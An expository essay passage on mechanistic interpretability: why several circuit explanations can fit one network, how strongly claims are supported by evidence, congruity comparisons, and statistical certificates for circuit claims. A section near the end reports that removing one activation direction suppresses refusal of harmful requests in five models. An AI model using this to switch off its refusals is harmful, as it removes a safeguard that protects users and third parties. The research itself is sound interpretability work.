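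Tests of neural networks can become circular in the same way. The results of interchange interventions on the two-bit network fit both an algorithm that outputs a and one that computes XOR and then undoes it. A researcher who admits only maps with a coordinate for XOR will find XOR, while one who looks only at the hidden units themselves will find a. When several descriptions fit equally well, the researcher's choice of admissible descriptions determines which one is found, and more data of the same kind cannot correct that choice.

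### Every explanation of a tiny network

Nobody can list all the explanations of a large model, but Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, came close for some very small ones. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three units each that, unlike the two-bit network, outputs XOR. They searched in two ways. In *where-then-what*, they started with a circuit that gives the right answers by itself, then worked out what each of its units computes. In *what-then-where*, they started with an algorithm, then looked for units that behave like its variables under interchange interventions.

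The first search found 85 circuits that gave the right answer on every input, with an average of 536 interpretations each. The second search covered only two algorithms. One checks that at least one bit is 1 and that not both are, and the other checks for "a but not b" and "b but not a". Both reached an IIA of 100%, in a total of 159 placements.

One unit can have several interpretations because someone has to decide when it counts as on. Suppose a unit's activation is 2 − a − b, where a and b are bits. The activation is 2 when both bits are 0, 1 when they differ, and 0 when both are 1. With a threshold of 1.5 the unit detects "neither", and with a threshold of 0.5 it detects "not both". Nothing in the network determines the threshold. Méloux and colleagues list all 24 interpretations of one circuit, and the circuit's first unit detects "not both" in half of them and "neither" in the other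 half.

The counts exaggerate the disagreement somewhat. A circuit with a superfluous connection counts as a separate circuit. In another network of the same size, the researchers tried 56 formulas for XOR, and four fitted. All four check whether both bits are 1 and whether both are 0, so they are closer to four wordings of one algorithm than to four different algorithms. The two algorithms in the main example are harder to dismiss as rewordings, because they rely on different facts about the input.

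Méloux and colleagues then tested what might narrow the choice.

| Change | Effect on the number of explanations |
|---|---|
| Hidden layers of 5 units instead of 2 | Median rose from 38 to 910,000 (circuit first) and from 8 to 3,700 (algorithm first) |
| Training to a lower error | Slightly fewer algorithms at the lowest errors, but as many placements for each |
| Noise in the training inputs | About half as many circuits, but more than twice as many interpretations in total |
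| Training on several logic gates at once | Fewer explanations, up to four gates |

Preferring the sparsest circuit did not single out one explanation either. Only the extra gates clearly helped in both searches, which suggests that the task is part of the problem. XOR has only four possible inputs, so a wrong explanation has few chances to fail.

A language model's task gives explanations many more chances to fail, but the model also has many more parts to build explanations from. Méloux and colleagues trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 circuits in its last few layers alone. Each circuit also works when attached to the complete earlier layers, so the whole network has at least 3,209.

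### Too little evidence or a redundant network

Several descriptions may fit because nobody has done the experiment that would separate them, or because the network does the same thing in more than one way. Suppose two units, u and v, both copy the value a. If only u is connected to the output, we cannot tell from recordings which unit matters, but we can find out by changing u. Now suppose instead that the output is 1 whenever u or v is 1. Switching off either unit on its own changes nothing, and no experiment can single out one of them as the circuit, because either is enough. The correct description is that the network has two copies, which we can confirm by switching off both.

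*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) studied this in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to continue sequences such as "A B C D … A B C" with "D". The researchers built the sequences from words of different frequencies and used ACDC to extract 75 circuits. The circuits looked specialised, and those for rare words were systematically larger, but the connections found for one frequency range also helped with the others. In the four larger models, the connections shared by most ranges recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

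Repeating the extraction within one frequency range also gave different circuits, so some of the apparent specialisation came from the method. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. They confirmed that the rules relied on different components, and the same tests distinguished them. This makes the finding of no real difference between frequencies much more credible.

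They suggest extracting a circuit several times, keeping the connections that most runs select, and testing every circuit on every condition. A more direct test of redundancy is whether parts of a circuit with nothing in common can each do the job. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) asks this about groups of neurons in pretrained language models, and tests every subset of a group. Some redundancy is probably unavoidable. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that circuits with little overlap can reproduce the same behaviour, because there are so many candidates that some add up to nearly the same output. (Forty connections already have about a trillion subsets.)

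Two analysts can also get different circuits by using different settings. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) asked whether circuits could serve as evidence in the technical documentation that the EU AI Act requires. The study ran circuit discovery on GPT-2 small with 15,840 combinations of published settings, of which 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed rule turned each circuit into a short statement about where the model identifies indirect objects and how many components take part. Pairs of these combinations gave different statements 73% of the time. The most common statement pointed to the early layers and the second most common to the late layers. The figure was still 59% among combinations with the same measure of success, and it was 27% for circuits of the same size.

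Mahale argues that this is not harmless redundancy, because which prompts one circuit got right was almost unrelated to which prompts another got right. But a third of the circuits had only 10 of the model's 32,491 connections, and the smallest circuits were about 51% accurate, roughly what guessing between two names would give. Such circuits do not explain the behaviour, so we should expect them to fail on different prompts. The study is better evidence that the analyst's settings determine the resulting statement than that GPT-2 contains many mechanisms. Mahale proposes that analysts declare which settings they consider defensible and report what share of them supports the claim, which is sensible on either reading. Here 41% of the settings supported the most common statement, below the 80% required by Mahale's most lenient standard.

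### Matching the claim to the evidence

Joshi and colleagues recommend that researchers state exactly what quantity they estimate and which hypotheses their evidence cannot distinguish. They sort claims by the computer scientist Judea Pearl's three levels of evidence. Their example is a model's refusal to answer harmful requests.

| Evidence | What it supports | What it does not support |
|---|---|---|
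| Observational: activations predict refusal | Refusal is decodable from this layer | The layer computes refusal |
| Interventional: changing activations changes how often the model refuses | Changes here affect refusal on the tested prompts | This is *the* refusal mechanism, or it works on new jailbreaks |
| Counterfactual: for one prompt that got past the model's defences, a certain change would have made it refuse | The change would have worked in this case | The change works on other prompts |

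A claim can fail because it needs evidence from a higher level, or because the evidence is of the right kind but fits several hypotheses. Patching, for example, can show that a set of components is enough to change an answer, but another set might also be enough. What researchers can identify therefore depends on what they can do to the model. Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings, one magnetised, that look and weigh the same but behave differently near a magnet.

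They regard counterfactual evidence as the hardest to get, as it is in medicine, where a patient cannot both take a drug and not take it. It is easier to get from a neural network, because researchers can rerun the same prompt with one change. The difficulty is deciding what to hold fixed and what the change stands for, which again depends on the mapping.

In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that the wording of 53.5% could suggest more than the evidence supported. Typical cases used "encodes" to describe the result of a probe or "the circuit" to describe the result of patching. The share falls to 47% if one doesn't count phrases that may be mere convention. Language models labelled the claims and counted "may encode" as "encodes". The figure therefore measures how easily someone could misread these papers, as Joshi and colleagues stress, and is weak evidence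 of how many findings are wrong.

Careful wording would prevent many of these misreadings, but it does not fix a bad mapping. The claim "Replacing this coordinate changes the output as the algorithm predicts" is about interventions, and interventional evidence supports it. But the claim is also true of the XOR map for the two-bit network.

### Comparing two networks without describing either

If the problem starts when someone proposes an algorithm, perhaps researchers can avoid proposing one. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) try to determine whether two networks work the same way without specifying how either one works. They consider two interpretations equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

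To approximate this, they make variants of each network by changing components that do not matter for the task. They then measure how well a linear map can turn one network's activations into another's. If the networks share an interpretation, a network should be no more similar to its own variants than to the other network. If r is the share of comparisons in which a network's own variant is at least as similar, their score is

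congruity = 1 − |2r − 1|.

An r of 0.5 gives a score of 1. If the network's own variant wins 95% of the time, the score is only 0.1.

Sun and Toneva tested the method on transformers that check whether a list contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once. They built six algorithms into the transformers, four that sort the list and two that count, and made 100 variants of each. Congruity was high between networks with the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 between different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting, so the method grouped the networks correctly without a description of either kind of algorithm.

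They also compared language models on indirect object identification. Earlier researchers had found that GPT-2 models use one circuit and Pythia models another. Congruity averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. This agrees with the earlier findings, but the families also differ in architecture and training data, which could make models within a family more similar whatever algorithm they use. Comparing two families known to share an algorithm would be a better test.

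The method removes one way for a hypothesis to influence its own test, because nobody has to name the variables. But it still uses a mapping. Sun and Toneva acknowledge that the level at which they compare interpretations "depends wholly on the interventions being performed" to make the variants. In the two-bit network, h₂ never affects the output, so the method would let it vary freely. A network that had discarded b would then count as another implementation, which would settle the question about XOR before any comparison. The choice of linear similarity also matters, and with no limits on the alignment maps, any algorithm would fit.

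### The price of a claim

Once someone has fixed what a claim means, it is possible to calculate how much evidence it needs. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The price of knowing how a network computes*, do this by asking which mechanism, out of all those that would make the claim false, is hardest to tell apart from the real one. The *information distance* D* is the average amount of evidence per trial that separates the two in the best available experiment. If researchers accept a probability α of asserting a false claim, a procedure that is sure to assert the true claim eventually needs at least

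log(1/α) / D*

trials on average, using natural logarithms.

Suppose the claim is that swapping certain attention heads gives the donor's answer on more than 90% of prompts. If the true rate is p, the nearest falsifying mechanism has a rate of exactly 0.9, and

D* = p log(p / 0.9) + (1 − p) log((1 − p) / 0.1).

For p = 0.95, D* is 0.0167. With α = 0.05, log(1/α) is about 3.0, so the claim needs at least about 180 interventions (3.0 / 0.0167).

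| True success rate | D* | Minimum average number of interventions |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.071 | 42 |
| 95% | 0.017 | 180 |
| 91% | 0.00057 | 5,200 |
| 90.1% | 0.0000056 | 540,000 |

Near the threshold, halving the gap means that testing the claim takes about four times as many interventions. This affects any statement about the size of a circuit, if size means the smallest number of heads that succeeds on more than 90% of prompts. A network whose best pair of heads succeeds on 90.1% has a circuit of two, and one whose best pair succeeds on 89.9% has a circuit of at least three. Telling these two cases apart takes hundreds of thousands of interventions.

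If D* is zero, no amount of data from the same experiment is enough to tell two descriptions apart. He and colleagues constructed two networks, one with feedback loops and the other a simple chain, that produce the same outputs with the same probabilities after the same delay. Experiments that only set the input and read the output at that delay cannot distinguish them. Recording a single internal unit distinguishes them with odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials. The information distance therefore shows when more data of the same kind will not help and which new measurement would.

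To test a claim, He and colleagues keep intervening on fresh prompts and track how well different mechanisms explain the results. In the basic version, they assert the claim once an average over all mechanisms explains the results at least 1/α times as well as the best mechanism that would make the claim false. They call such a rule a *certificate*. It keeps the chance of asserting a false claim below α, even though the researchers look at the data to decide when to stop.

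They applied this to seven language models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters, on indirect object identification, recalling capital cities and multiple-choice questions. They registered each claim in advance, along with the number of interventions they expected to need. Of 223 claims that at most a certain number of heads suffice, they certified 220, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions each. The number of interventions fell within the predicted range for 89% of them. The researchers registered only claims that a pilot study had already supported, so the results do not imply that 99% of all claims about circuits are true.

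Researchers usually estimate success rates on a batch of prompts and compare the best one with the threshold. In GPT-2 models, claims that were false by half a percentage point passed this test 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% of the time with 2,000. This is partly due to selection, as in the brain scans, because the practice picks the best of hundreds of sets of heads on the same prompts. The certificates led to none of these errors in 3,600 attempts.

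He and colleagues also examined ten training runs of Pythia-160M that differed only in their random seed. All ten models were 91 to 99% accurate on indirect object identification. One head was enough in two of the models, two heads were enough in four, and three were enough in three. The smallest set found in the tenth model had five heads. Different numbers of heads need not mean different algorithms, since one model may spread over three heads what another does in one. But finding a circuit in one run doesn't show that it exists in another. A circuit also may not last through training. In one run, accuracy stayed above 94% from step 20,000 onwards while the best single head's success rate fell from a peak of 93% to 29%.

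Showing that some small circuit suffices takes only one example, which is much less work than ruling out every smaller set to show that no smaller circuit does. Ruling out all single heads took about 1,000 interventions per model, and ruling out all pairs took 100,000 to 300,000.

### What a certificate takes for granted

A certificate guards against sampling error but not against a bad mapping. Suppose we apply the XOR map to the two-bit network and claim that replacing the first coordinate gives the output predicted by the XOR algorithm more than 90% of the time. The true rate is 100%, so D* is log(1/0.9), or 0.105, and about 29 interventions could certify the claim. The certificate would be valid and the claim true. But the claim rules out only mechanisms that succeed 90% of the time or less under this map, and so it does not rule out a network that never compares the bits.

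He and colleagues write that certificates need "only a stream of outcomes" from a candidate, so they also work for learned subspaces and sparse features. But because a certificate uses only the outcomes, it cannot show whether the network or the map produced them.

The results on refusal also depend on definitions. In five models, using 120 to 200 interventions per model, He and colleagues certified that removing a single direction prevents refusal of more than 90% of harmful requests. Refusal rates fell from between 65% and 91% to at most 1.4%. They counted a response as a refusal if one of a list of phrases appeared in its first 12 tokens, so a refusal worded differently would count as compliance. The certificate also doesn't establish what the direction represents. The researchers found it by comparing activations on harmful and harmless instructions, so it might represent harmfulness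 rather than a decision to refuse.

For circuits, the researchers swapped heads only at the last token and used a single threshold. A certificate controls the error within one combination of settings, but Mahale measured how much the answer changes between combinations, so a claim with a valid certificate could still fail Mahale's standard.

Certificates help test a hypothesis when its rivals predict different outcomes, as in the transplant test for global workspaces. For the claim that more than half of the transplants produce the recombination answer, D* is about 0.57 at the measured rate of 97.2%, so the minimum is only five or six transplants. Most of the work in that experiment went into making the rival mechanisms give different answers.
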